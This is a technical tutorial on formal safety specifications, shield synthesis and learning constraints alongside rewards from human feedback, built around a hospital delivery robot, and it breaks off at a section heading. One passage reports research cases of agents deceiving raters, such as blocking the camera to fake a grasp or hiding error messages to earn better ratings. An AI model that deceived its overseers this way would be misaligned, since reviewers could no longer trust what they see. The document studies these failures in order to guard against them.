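# Keeping formal safety constraints intact while an agent learns from human feedback

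## Constraints written in logic and rewards learned from people

Formal constraints and human feedback are two ways to specify how an agent should behave. A formal constraint is a rule written in a logic with exact semantics, so a program can check whether a run of the agent obeys it. In learning from human feedback, people compare examples of the agent's behaviour instead of writing rules. A program then fits a scoring function to their choices, and training pushes the agent towards behaviour that scores well.

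Rules suit requirements that someone can state in advance and that should hold without exception, but people can use comparisons to convey qualities they recognise and struggle to write down. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) give the example of a self-driving car. They expressed the requirements to stay in lane, stop at red lights and obey the speed limit in temporal logic, and left the passenger's wish to arrive quickly but smoothly to learning.

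Suppose a hospital robot carries medicines and samples between wards. One patient room is under isolation, and the robot may not enter until the infection-control team has cleared it. To improve the robot's service, staff compare pairs of its recorded runs and mark the one they prefer, which is mostly the faster delivery. But some deliveries are for the isolation room, where waiting at the door for clearance adds minutes.

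### The agent and its reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error on a numerical reward. It usually models the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ giving the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward function, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The robot's state would include its position, its load and whether clearance has come through, and its actions are to drive, wait or hand over.

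A policy $\pi$ assigns each state a probability for each action. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, the discounted sum of all rewards:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

If a delivery is worth 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, a delivery after 40 steps contributes 0.67 to the return and one after 60 steps contributes 0.55. Discounting therefore favours faster deliveries even before staff give any feedback.

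A penalty for entering the room early is only one term in this sum, so a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it. The agent also has to try actions to learn what they do. For both reasons, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article in Communications of the ACM, states that ordinary reinforcement learning gives no safety guarantee during training or afterwards, even when unsafe actions carry a penalty.

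### Learning the reward from comparisons

Hospital staff would find it hard to write a reward function for a good delivery, but they can tell which of two deliveries they like better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, turned judgements of this kind into a training reward for simulated robots and Atari games. Their raters watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and marked the better one. To get from choices to scores they used a model that Bradley and Terry had published in 1952. If $r(A)$ is the total reward that the scoring function assigns to run $A$, the probability that a rater prefers $A$ to $B$ is

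$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Raters choose $A$ about 73% of the time when it leads by one point and about 95% of the time when it leads by three. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when the better option is obvious.

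The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding the same amount to every score therefore leaves every probability unchanged, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. This means the comparisons don't set a zero point, and so don't set a score below which behaviour counts as forbidden.

For language models the procedure has settled into a standard sequence, which Liu and colleagues describe. Developers first train the model to imitate good answers written by people. They then fit a reward model to comparisons between answers, and finally they use reinforcement learning to raise the reward model's score. The objective in that last stage has two terms:

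$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x, y)\,] \; - \; \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is a prompt and $y$ the model's response; for the robot, $x$ would be a delivery order and $y$ a whole run. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The reward model is only an approximation, so without the penalty, training can push the policy toward outputs that the reward model scores far too highly.

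This penalty limits drift, but it is a poor substitute for a rule. Suppose the robot at the door can either wait or go in at once, and the starting policy goes in early one time in a thousand. If the reward model scores early entry one point higher than waiting and $\beta$ is 0.1, the policy that maximises the objective multiplies the starting odds by $e^{10}$, roughly 22,000, and early entry rises from 0.1% to about 96%. With $\beta$ at 1, it stays below 0.3%. Whether the robot keeps out of the room would then depend on a tuning parameter that engineers usually choose for other reasons.

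### Rules as formulas over traces

A logical rule is built from atomic propositions, basic statements that are true or false at each step. The robot needs two: *enter* ("the robot is in the isolation room") and *cleared* ("the room has clearance"). The labelling function determines which of them are true in a given state. In practice it is a piece of code, a sensor or a trained classifier; *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a set of event detectors. Applying the function at each step of a run produces a trace. For example, a trace might have nothing true in the first two steps, *cleared* true in the third, and both *cleared* and *enter* true in the fourth. A specification is a formula that separates allowed traces from forbidden ones.

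*SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that follow logical specifications, and *PlatoLTL* (2026), a method for training one agent on many such specifications, both assume that a labelling function is available, as research papers tend to do. Somebody has to build the hospital's labelling function, and a formula can be no more accurate than the labels it receives.

The most common language for specifications is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. It adds operators for time to the ordinary "and" ($\wedge$), "or" ($\vee$), "not" ($\neg$) and "if … then" ($\rightarrow$).

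| Operator | Written | Holds at a step if | Example for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| always | **G** φ | φ holds at this step and at every later one | **G** ¬collision |
| eventually | **F** φ | φ holds at this step or at some later one | **F** delivered |
| next | **X** φ | φ holds at the following step | **G** (alarm → **X** stopped) |
| until | φ **U** ψ | ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every step before that | parked **U** loaded |

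The operators "next" and "until" are enough to define the other temporal operators. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) defines "eventually φ" as "true until φ" and "always φ" as "not eventually not φ".

The isolation rule looks like a case for until: ¬enter **U** cleared. But this formula also demands that clearance arrive at some point. If the infection-control team never clears the room and the robot never goes in, the formula is false although the robot did everything right. Weak until, written **W**, drops the demand. Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, a catalogue of formulas for common requirements, defines "p weak-until q" as "always p, or p until q", and lists "S precedes P" as ¬P **W** S. That is exactly the form the hospital needs:

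$$\neg\,\text{enter} \;\; \mathbf{W} \;\; \text{cleared}$$

The formula covers only one isolation order. Once the room has been cleared, no later entry can violate the formula, even if the room is isolated again the next day. A version for repeated orders would be **G** (order → (¬enter **W** cleared)), where *order* is true at the step when a new isolation begins and *cleared* is reset to false at that same step. The single-order formula is enough to explain the methods.

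Replacing until with weak until also moves the rule into a different class of property. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the distinction between safety and liveness properties its standard form. Every violation of a safety property shows in some finite piece of the trace, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair it. The isolation rule is a safety property because once the robot enters without prior clearance, the rule is permanently broken. No finite piece of the trace can refute a liveness property, because the good event may still come. "The robot eventually delivers the package" is a liveness property, since the robot could still satisfy it after three days without a delivery. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property, and they used until as an example. For the robot, ¬enter **U** cleared splits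 into the weak-until rule and "clearance eventually comes".

Adding a deadline can turn a requirement into a safety property. "The robot delivers within 30 minutes" is a safety property because any failure is clear by minute 31. A program that watches a running agent has only a finite piece of the trace, so it can catch violations only of safety properties. Alshiekh et al. and Hamel-De le Court et al. both use only safety formulas, for algorithmic reasons. For each such formula there is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, that recognises exactly the pieces of trace that already amount to a violation. The isolation rule needs three states: *waiting*, *released* and *violated*. The automaton starts in *waiting*, then moves to *released* when it receives *cleared*, or to *violated* if it receives *enter* without *cleared*. It never leaves either of those two states.

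### What comparisons leave open

Staff who care about infection control might teach the robot the rule through their comparisons, without any formula. This can fail in several ways, and not all of them have the same fix.

Raters may not see a constraint violation. *Learning from human preferences* (OpenAI, 2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues for depth. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) showed that the problem is general. They modelled a rater who sees part of what happened and judges a run by its expected value given what was visible. They proved that even with unlimited comparisons, the standard procedure favours the policy whose runs look best to the rater, at least where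 the same events always produce the same view. In their simplest example, a software assistant hides error messages from a failed installation and gets a better rating because the log looks clean.

Nurses can make the same mistake with the hospital recordings, because a video of the robot rolling through a door does not show whether the ward's computer had issued clearance. Suppose a nurse values a fast delivery with clearance at 1, a slow one at 0.4 and an uncleared entry at −10. If she believes that 95% of the entries she watches had clearance, a fast entry has an expected value of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45, so she will tend to pick it over the slow delivery, even when the entry she is watching was a violation.

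Raters may also see the violation and prefer it, though the evidence for this is indirect and comes from language models. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) note that helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict, for instance when a user wants help with something dangerous, and that developers commonly train a single reward model to cover both. Models optimised for helpfulness may then produce unsafe answers. A porter with a queue of late deliveries could likewise judge that one early entry was worth the four minutes it saved, and a reward model that learned this judgement accurately would favour the violation.

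Finally, the raters may never see a violation. Christiano and colleagues used 700 comparisons for most of their simulated robotics tasks. If the hospital did the same, staff would watch 1,400 runs, and if one run in a thousand included an early entry, there would be about a one-in-four chance that they saw none. Short clips add to the problem because clearance may come minutes before entry, and a two-second clip cannot show both. A reward model's response to behaviour absent from its data is unpredictable. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, the reward model captured part of the goal and the resulting behaviour was sometimes bizarre. One agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept up endless volleys. They concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the policy changes. Continued feedback helps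 with bad behaviour that becomes common, but less with a serious error that stays rare.

### Where a rule can act

An engineer who wants the isolation rule to hold regardless of the staff's preferences can apply it in four places. A shield checks the agent's actions and blocks or replaces any move after which a violation could become unavoidable. A reward machine tracks the labels and sets the reward according to what has happened so far in the run. Training can use a cost model, fitted to people's judgements of harm, to cap expected harm while the reward model guides everything else the agent learns. A runtime monitor follows the running system's trace and reports or stops a violation.

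Whichever of these the hospital picks, its staff will keep comparing runs and the reward will keep changing, so an auditor has to ask which guarantees survive a change of reward. The auditor also has to ask how useful a guarantee is when the labels are wrong, for example when the ward's computer lists a room as cleared and it is not. A third question is where the approach stops scaling between a hospital corridor, which has a handful of rooms and events that matter, and open-ended computer tasks, where an agent can cause harm in ways that nobody listed beforehand.

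## How to obtain the constraint

A shield, a reward machine and a runtime monitor all start from a specification. An engineer can write the hospital's specification as a formula, a language model can translate the infection-control team's instructions into one, or a program can infer one from staff judgements of the robot's runs. Any of these methods can produce a well-formed formula that differs from what the hospital meant.

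### Writing the formula

An engineer first has to choose a fragment, the part of the logic that formulas may use. The simplest fragment contains only invariants, conditions that each step must satisfy on its own, such as **G** (enter → cleared). This invariant works if the ward's computer reports clearance as a standing status. If the computer instead sends one message at the moment of clearance, *cleared* is true for a single step and the invariant forbids entry a minute later. The weak-until rule, ¬enter **W** cleared, works with both kinds of signal because it depends on whether clearance has already come.

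The engineer can derive the rule's safety automaton by working out, after each step, what the rest of the trace must satisfy. In the state *waiting*, the rest of the trace must satisfy the whole formula. In *released*, it has nothing left to satisfy, and in *violated*, no continuation can satisfy the formula. Three states are enough because no other cases can arise.

The version for repeated isolation orders, **G** (order → (¬enter **W** cleared)), also has three states, but clearance now leads back to the start:

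| State | Labels at the next step | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| open | no new order | open |
| open | new order, robot outside | isolated |
| open | new order, robot inside | violated |
| isolated | *cleared* | open |
| isolated | *enter* without *cleared* | violated |
| isolated | neither | isolated |
| violated | anything | violated |

The third row shows a mistake in the formula. If an order arrives while the robot is in the room, the robot has broken the rule before it can react. Since an order might come at any time, a robot that must never break this rule can never enter the room. The engineer can fix this by defining *enter* as "the robot crosses the doorway from outside" and starting the prohibition one step after the order: **G** (order → **X** (¬enter **W** cleared)). The error is much easier to see in the table than in the formula, which is a good reason to draw up the automaton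 before building anything on it.

The choice of fragment also limits what an agent can learn by trial and error. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy, with high probability and after a reasonable number of samples in every environment, if and only if the formula is finitary. A formula is finitary if its truth is always settled within some fixed number of steps. "No early entry in the next 100 steps" is finitary. The isolation rule is not, because a trace with neither clearance nor entry leaves it undecided however long the trace runs. The theorem assumes that the engineer already has the formula, and covers only learning to satisfy it.

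The proof rests on two environments that look alike for a long time. Suppose the robot can wait in a left or a right bay. In one bay, a passing bed pushes it into the uncleared room with probability $p$ at each step. In the other, a porter wheels it away to safety with the same probability. A robot that keeps waiting in the wrong bay ends up in the room with certainty, but until it has seen one of these events it can only guess which bay is which. The chance of seeing nothing in $N$ steps is at least $(1-p)^N$, and for any $N$ there is a $p$ small enough to bring this close to 1. To be right with probability $1-\delta$, the robot needs

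$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

samples. For 95% confidence that is about 230 if $p$ is 0.01 and about 23,000 if $p$ is 0.0001. The robot doesn't know $p$, so it can't tell when it has seen enough. Yang and colleagues also ran several published algorithms on such environments and found that the samples needed rose steeply as $p$ fell.

The paper lists ways around the result. The engineer can fix a horizon, supply a lower bound on the environment's transition probabilities, accept whatever accuracy the algorithm reaches (possibly none), or replace LTL with a discounted version. A fixed horizon suits the hospital because, at one step per second, "no early entry during this eight-hour shift" is a finitary formula over 28,800 steps. The theorem also doesn't rule out shields, since an engineer computes a shield from a model known in advance and doesn't estimate $p$ from samples.

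### How often people misread formulas

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) began after a roboticist made a mistake explaining LTL in a talk, and neither the speaker nor a partly expert audience noticed. The researchers ran four rounds over two years. In the first, 90 students in an applied logic course wrote and answered questions. The researchers then gave the most revealing questions to 57 students from the next year's course, 29 researchers with prior exposure to LTL, and 11 more students who reasoned aloud.

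Participants did worst at writing formulas. Both later groups of students got 47% of their translations from English into LTL wrong, and the researchers got 28% wrong. When translating from LTL into English, the two student groups got 23% and 24% wrong, and the researchers 15%. Participants did best when they only had to say whether a given trace satisfied a given formula. Across the last three rounds, Greenman and colleagues traced 82 of 728 such answers to a misconception.

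Two of the common errors would matter at the hospital. The most frequent mistake in writing formulas was leaving out an "always". Without its **G**, the first repeated-order rule becomes order → (¬enter **W** cleared), which LTL evaluates only at the first step. Unless an isolation begins at that step, every trace satisfies the formula and the robot can enter whenever it reaches the door. When reading formulas, half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 confused until with weak until. An engineer who confused them would write ¬enter **U** cleared and believe that it allows the robot to wait forever.

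A second person's review may not catch such errors. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested 62 people, 13 of them familiar with formal methods, on specifications for a team playing capture the flag on a grid. For each of 30 cases, participants decided whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, some satisfying plan would lose, or no plan could satisfy it. They were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points, compared with 33% for random guessing. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat. Rewriting the formulas as indented English or as decision trees made no significant difference.

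Participants also tended to approve specifications. They usually recognised valid ones, but when a specification permitted a losing plan, they were wrong more often than right, and almost as confident as when they were right. A safety reviewer who makes this mistake approves a rule that permits harm. The study's specifications had 17 to 49 symbols, so the isolation rule should be easier, although Siu and colleagues found no significant effect of complexity within that range. Since people judge traces better than they write formulas, a hospital would do well to show the infection-control team a few short runs, each marked with the formula's verdict, and ask whether they agree.

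### Translating from plain language

With a language model, staff don't have to write the formal notation themselves, but the model makes its own errors. In *SCP-NL2TL*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 twenty worked examples and asked it to translate instructions into STL and LTL. Depending on difficulty, 42% to 55% of the STL formulas and 50% to 65% of the LTL formulas were not equivalent to the reference. A smaller model that other researchers had fine-tuned for this task was wrong only about 2% of the time. Incorrect formulas from either model can look as well formed as correct ones.

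Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns an unreliable confidence score into a set of candidate answers with a stated error rate. The user takes calibration examples with known answers, records the model's confidence in the right answer for each, and uses these scores to set a cutoff. For a new input, the set contains every answer whose confidence is above the cutoff. If the new input comes from the same distribution as the calibration examples, the set contains the right answer with at least the chosen probability.

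Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, apply this to a formula built one symbol at a time. At each step the program asks a language model ten times for the next operator or atomic proposition, and treats the share of valid responses that give a symbol as the model's confidence in it. To set a cutoff, they took 200 instructions with known formulas and recorded, for each instruction, the lowest share that the correct symbol received at any step from either of two models. For a target of 95%, the cutoff is the tenth-lowest of these 200 values. If one symbol passes the cutoff, the program uses it. If several pass, it consults the second model and keeps the symbols on which both agree. If several still remain, it asks the user.

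With a target of 99%, the method translated 99.2% of test instructions correctly and asked the user for help on 4% of formulas. Without the second model, it asked for help on 36.5%. The test instructions all concerned robot deliveries and used four actions, a much narrower task than the benchmark on which GPT-5.2 did badly.

The guarantee is an average over instructions from the calibration distribution, and it assumes a user who picks the right symbol whenever the list contains it. It gives little assurance about any single formula, and the hospital may have only one isolation rule. The calibration data also define what counts as correct. Sundarsingh and colleagues translate "Avoid going to region 5 until you reach street 4" with the strong until, which requires that the robot eventually reach the street. That is harmless when reaching the street is up to the robot. A translator calibrated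 on the same convention would turn "stay out until the room is cleared" into ¬enter **U** cleared and count it as a success, although clearance depends on other people. The region 5 instruction also mentions a delivery, and a second, non-equivalent formula fits its wording. Sundarsingh and colleagues chose one reading, counted the other as wrong, and note that a user with different habits could undermine the guarantee.

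A set of candidates also doesn't help a planner much, because it can execute only one formula. Wang and colleagues therefore calibrate a rule for accepting or withholding the model's formula. They translate the formula back into English and have another model compare the result with the instruction. They also translate the instruction into a formula five times and check how many of the results are equivalent. They accept the formula if the combined score passes a cutoff, which is set to keep the expected rate of accepted wrong formulas below a chosen limit.

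That rate counts all instructions, including the withheld ones, so it can understate the share of accepted formulas that are wrong. With a limit of 10%, the system accepted 34.7% of GPT-5.2's STL translations, so up to 29% of the accepted formulas could be wrong without exceeding the limit. On LTL, the model's error rates were so high that the system accepted nothing. When Wang and colleagues tested on instructions of a different difficulty from the calibration set, the rate of accepted errors rose to between 10.9% and 15.1%. A filter for unusual instructions brought four of the six cases back under 10%.

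### Inferring the formula from human feedback

Sometimes staff can recognise a bad run but nobody can state the rule it broke. *Joint Learning of Policy with Unknown Temporal Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yifru and Baheri, 2023) proposes learning the rule and the policy together in two nested optimisation loops. The outer loop searches for an STL formula that separates safe traces from unsafe ones. The inner loop trains a policy to satisfy the current formula.

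The outer loop starts with 1,000 random traces, each with a label of safe or unsafe, and a random population of formulas. It scores each formula $\varphi$ by

$$F(\varphi) = N_{\text{safe}} + N_{\text{unsafe}} + \left|\bar\rho_{\text{safe}} - \bar\rho_{\text{unsafe}}\right|$$

where $N_{\text{safe}}$ is the number of safe traces that satisfy the formula, $N_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the number of unsafe traces that violate it, and the last term is the gap between the two groups' average robustness. An evolutionary algorithm discards the worse half of the population, then mutates and recombines the rest. The inner loop rewards the agent at the end of each episode with the robustness of its trace, plus 100 if the trace satisfies the formula. The trained policy produces new traces, an expert labels them, and the outer loop resumes with the larger data set until enough of the new traces are safe.

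Yifru and Baheri tested this on grids where the agent had to reach an unknown goal under an unknown time limit:

| Grid | Unsafe traces in the first batch | Unsafe traces in the last batch | Traces misclassified by the final formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 73.2% | 1.2% | 2% |
| 8 × 8 | 86.7% | 4.3% | 4% |
| 10 × 10 | 91.4% | 11.1% | 6% |

In these experiments a program, not a person, labelled the policies' traces. It computed the labels from the true constraint, so they contained no mistakes, yet on the largest grid one trace in nine was still unsafe at the end. Yifru and Baheri also give a convergence proof, but for each loop it assumes that the other has already converged, so it doesn't establish that the two converge together.

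The score handles rare violations poorly. If three of the 1,000 traces contain an early entry, a formula that ignores early entry loses three points out of roughly a thousand, which a slightly larger robustness gap can offset. A follow-up, *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning* (Yifru and Baheri, 2024), takes the formula's template from an expert and uses the program to find only the numbers in it. This greatly shrinks the search, but someone must already know the form of the rule, and a template without *cleared* can never yield the isolation rule.

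Demonstrations can also suggest a constraint. If porters who steer the robot by hand always wait at the door, even though going in would be faster, there is probably a rule against going in. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) searches for a formula that every demonstration satisfies but previously learned policies often violate. It then trains a new policy to maximise reward under that formula and adds the policy's traces to the search. Many formulas fit the same demonstrations, so it penalises long ones.

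Feedback can also adjust how strict a shield is. In *Human-Feedback Shield Synthesis for Perceived Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Marta, Pek and colleagues (2022) observe that formal methods often assume a hostile environment and so restrict the agent too much. They aim for behaviour that people perceive as safe. Their inner loop trains policies under shields of adjustable strictness, and their outer loop shows people examples of the behaviour and updates the shields' parameters from their responses. In two user studies with a mobile robot moving around people, the method produced policies that participants perceived as safe, and it tolerated noisy feedback. This makes sense for setting the distance the robot keeps from a patient in a corridor, where people's comfort is much of what matters. It would be a bad way to set the isolation rule, because nurses who can't see whether a room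 has clearance may perceive an early entry as safe, and their feedback would loosen the shield.

Pairwise comparisons, the kind of feedback the hospital already collects, can also yield an automaton. Rahmani and Fu (2025), in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, learn one whose states carry ranks, with a partial order over the ranks. A person may call two traces equally good or incomparable, a distinction that a single reward score cannot represent. Finding the smallest such automaton is hard, because deciding whether one with at most $k$ states fits the data is NP-complete. Their algorithm recovers the correct automaton if the comparisons form a "characteristic sample", one rich enough to tell all the relevant states apart, but a hospital cannot know whether its comparisons do. The automaton also only ranks behaviour, as do reward machines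 learned from preferences and STL formulas with learned weights, so even if "entered early" gets the lowest rank, somebody still has to decide that this rank is forbidden.

The most efficient approach so far is to let the learner choose the traces. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, start with ten labelled traces and list every formula up to a given size that agrees with them. The learner picks two of the remaining formulas, constructs a trace on which they disagree, and asks the teacher whether that trace is acceptable. Either answer eliminates at least one formula. The process ends when no remaining formula disagrees with the current one on any trace.

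Roy and Huang tested 36 target formulas in LTL over finite traces, with up to 5.1 million candidates. Their learner identified every target when it compared all rival formulas. It needed 16.2 labels on average when traces could be arbitrary, and 12.5 when they had to be possible in a given environment. The isolation rule would have size 6 in their notation, and targets of that size took 18.6 labels on average. Plain-language hints from teachers reduced the number of queries by up to 16%. But when the learner used wrong hints to narrow its search, it found the target in only 54% to 74% of runs, even when it compared all rivals.

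The teacher in these experiments was a program that never made a mistake, and the candidate list always contained the true rule. A single wrong answer from a human teacher would eliminate that rule for good. Roy and Huang leave human teachers and noisy labels to future work.

### A guarantee about the inferred formula

Suppose the hospital infers its rule from four labelled runs of three steps each:

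| Run | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Staff label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | *cleared* | *cleared*, *enter* | acceptable |
| B | – | – | – | acceptable |
| C | *enter* | – | *cleared* | unacceptable |
| D | – | *enter* | *cleared*, *enter* | unacceptable |

The true rule, ¬enter **W** cleared, agrees with all four labels, but so does the shorter formula ¬enter ∧ **X** ¬enter, "the robot stays out for the first two steps". A learner that tries small formulas first would reach the shorter one before the true rule. If clearance is late, this inferred formula still permits the robot to enter at step 3 without it. A shield built from the formula would let the robot through, and a monitor would report no violation. Both would be working correctly, and a proof that the robot always satisfies the inferred formula would also be valid. These guarantees cover the hospital's actual rule only as far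 as the inferred formula agrees with it.

Testing on more random runs helps only a little. If a formula agrees with staff on 300 fresh runs, the hospital can be 95% confident that it misjudges at most 1% of runs of that kind, but at 100 deliveries a day that could still mean one misjudged run daily. In Roy and Huang's simulated environments, a learner that compared only three rivals at a time stopped at a wrong formula in 135 runs, and 300 random tests exposed just 21 of these.

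One distinguishing query would settle the hospital's case by asking whether the robot may enter at step 3 if clearance has not come. But a learner can only ask about differences that its atomic propositions express. If *cleared* means that some room on the ward has clearance, no trace over *enter* and *cleared* can show the robot entering the wrong room. Staff could then answer every query correctly without the learner finding the rule they had in mind.

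## How to build a shield

An engineer can compute a shield from a specification before the robot starts acting. Alshiekh and colleagues brought this method to reinforcement learning in 2017. They adapted a 2015 proposal by Bloem and others for reactive systems, which are programs that respond continually to inputs from their surroundings.

The computation has two inputs: the safety automaton and an abstract model of the environment, which lists what can happen after each action. The model needs only the features relevant to the rule, so it can leave out what the robot is carrying. It must also be conservative, meaning it may include events that never happen in the hospital but must not omit any that do. The reward isn't an input, so the engineer can compute the shield without knowing what staff prefer.

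### The safety game

Shield synthesis treats the robot's work as a game. The agent chooses actions, and the environment answers with anything the model allows, including the worst case. The engineer's program then works through five steps:

1. Pair every automaton state with every state of the environment model. One such pair might be "*waiting*, position 3, speed 2".
2. Mark every pair whose automaton state is *violated* as lost.
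3. Work backwards. Mark a state as lost if, whichever action the agent takes there, the environment has a response that leads to a lost state.
4. Repeat step 3 until a pass adds nothing new. This stopping point is the fixpoint, and the states that remain form the winning region.
5. In each winning state, allow exactly those actions after which every possible response stays inside the winning region.

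If $L_0$ is the set of states marked in step 2, each backward pass computes

$$L_{k+1} = L_k \cup \{\, s : \text{for every action } a \text{ some response } e \text{ leads from } s \text{ into } L_k \,\}$$

The passes must end because the number of states is finite, and the running time grows only linearly with the size of the game.

No shield exists if the starting state is itself lost. This would happen if the hospital combined the isolation rule with "deliver inside the isolation room within 30 minutes". Clearance could take 31 minutes, so the robot would have to break one rule or the other. The program finds this conflict before deployment, and the hospital then has to relax a requirement.

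### A robot that has to brake

Suppose the corridor leads to the isolation room at cell 6. The robot has a position $x$ and a speed of 0, 1 or 2 cells per step. At each step it changes its speed by at most 1 and then moves by the new speed. While the automaton is in *waiting*, the robot may not reach cell 6. It can't count on clearance arriving in time, because the environment can withhold it.

Step 2 marks every state at cell 6 or beyond. The first backward pass adds one more, position 5 at speed 2, since even a robot that brakes to speed 1 there moves into cell 6. The second pass adds nothing. At position 4 and speed 2, for example, the robot can brake to speed 1, move to position 5 and stop there on the next step. The winning region is therefore every state with

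$$x + \frac{v(v-1)}{2} \le 5$$

where the fraction is the distance the robot still covers if it brakes as hard as it can. The shield allows these actions while the automaton is in *waiting*:

| Position | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | hold, accelerate | brake, hold, accelerate | brake, hold |
| 3 | hold, accelerate | brake, hold | brake |
| 4 | hold, accelerate | brake, hold | brake |
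| 5 | hold | brake | lost |

At position 3 and speed 2, the shield forbids holding speed because that would take the robot to position 5 at speed 2, which breaks no rule yet but makes a violation unavoidable. A check that looked only for cell 6 on the next step would let the robot hold speed and detect the problem one step too late. When *cleared* arrives, the automaton moves to *released* and the shield allows every action.

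The limits are harder to guess in larger systems. Alshiekh and colleagues shielded the inflow valve of a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The resulting game had 602 states, and the shield refused to open the valve above 93 litres. This limit, which the specification doesn't state, arises because up to two litres may flow in per second for three seconds while nothing flows out.

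Alshiekh and colleagues proved that such shields are correct and minimally interfering. Correctness means that if the environment behaves as the model allows, no trace violates the specification and the agent always has at least one action left. Minimal interference means that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and everything observed so far, the action could lead to a violation that no later choice could rule out.

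The correctness proof covers only behaviour that the model includes. In the game, any event outside the model counts as a win for the agent, so the shield promises nothing after one occurs. If the floor is wet and the brakes fail, a shield built on perfect brakes gives no protection. (A wrong reading of *cleared* defeats it too, even if the model of the robot's motion is perfect.)

The engineer could let the environment cancel any braking action. The first backward pass would then mark position 5 at speed 1 and position 4 at speed 2 as well, and later passes would continue back along the corridor until every moving state was marked. Because a worst-case game treats a rare brake failure the same as a frequent one, the shield would keep the robot safe by never letting it start moving.

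### Before or after the agent's choice

An engineer can put the shield before or after the agent's decision. A pre-shield, which Alshiekh and colleagues call preemptive, gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the choice if it is unsafe.

With a pre-shield, the agent makes the final decision, but the learning algorithm must accept a list of forbidden actions. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that common algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) and deep Q-learning have versions that accept one. A post-shield works with any agent, including a supplier's finished policy that the hospital can't retrain, but it may pick a poor substitute for an unsafe action. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore have the agent rank actions, and the shield takes the first safe one.

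When the shield replaces an action, the learning algorithm must also credit any reward to the action the robot carried out. Suppose the robot at position 3 and speed 2 chooses to hold, the shield brakes instead, and a reward follows. If the algorithm credited that reward only to holding, and not to braking, the agent would learn a false link between action and outcome. A reward model trained on staff comparisons is suitable here because staff watch recordings of what the robot did and never see what it proposed.

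The algorithm may also update its estimate for the rejected action, though the papers differ on this. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two options, which are to penalize the rejected action or to give it the same reward that the replacement earned. In one of their grid worlds, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty found the best path. However, if rejected actions earn the same reward as their replacements, the agent has no reason to stop proposing unsafe ones, and even a penalty doesn't guarantee that it will stop. The shield therefore has to stay on after training.

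*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) instead assigns rejected actions a value of zero. Its shield improves during training and may wrongly allow an unsafe action early on. If that action earned a high reward, the agent could otherwise keep proposing it long after the shield starts rejecting it. A value of zero deters the agent because the method assumes that rewards are never negative.

With either kind of shield, an algorithm that converges on Markov decision processes still converges, provided that the shield's rule for replacing actions stays fixed. This is because the shield and the environment then form another Markov decision process. In general, the agent must observe the shield's state as well as its own. For instance, the hospital robot must observe whether the automaton is in *waiting* or *released*, because it should behave differently in each state even at the same position.

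*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a simulation that shows how a shield affects learning. A drone on a grid had to deliver a package without hitting buildings or a second drone. The researchers built the shield on the assumption that the second drone was actively trying to cause a collision. The agent earned a reward at the target, a penalty for each violation and a small penalty for every step. The researchers compared PPO with and without a pre-shield over five runs. The shielded agent never violated the rule, even in training, and learned in a fraction of the time because the shield handled the hard part of the task, avoiding the other drone. The unshielded agent eventually reached a similar reward, after many collisions.

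### Accepting some risk

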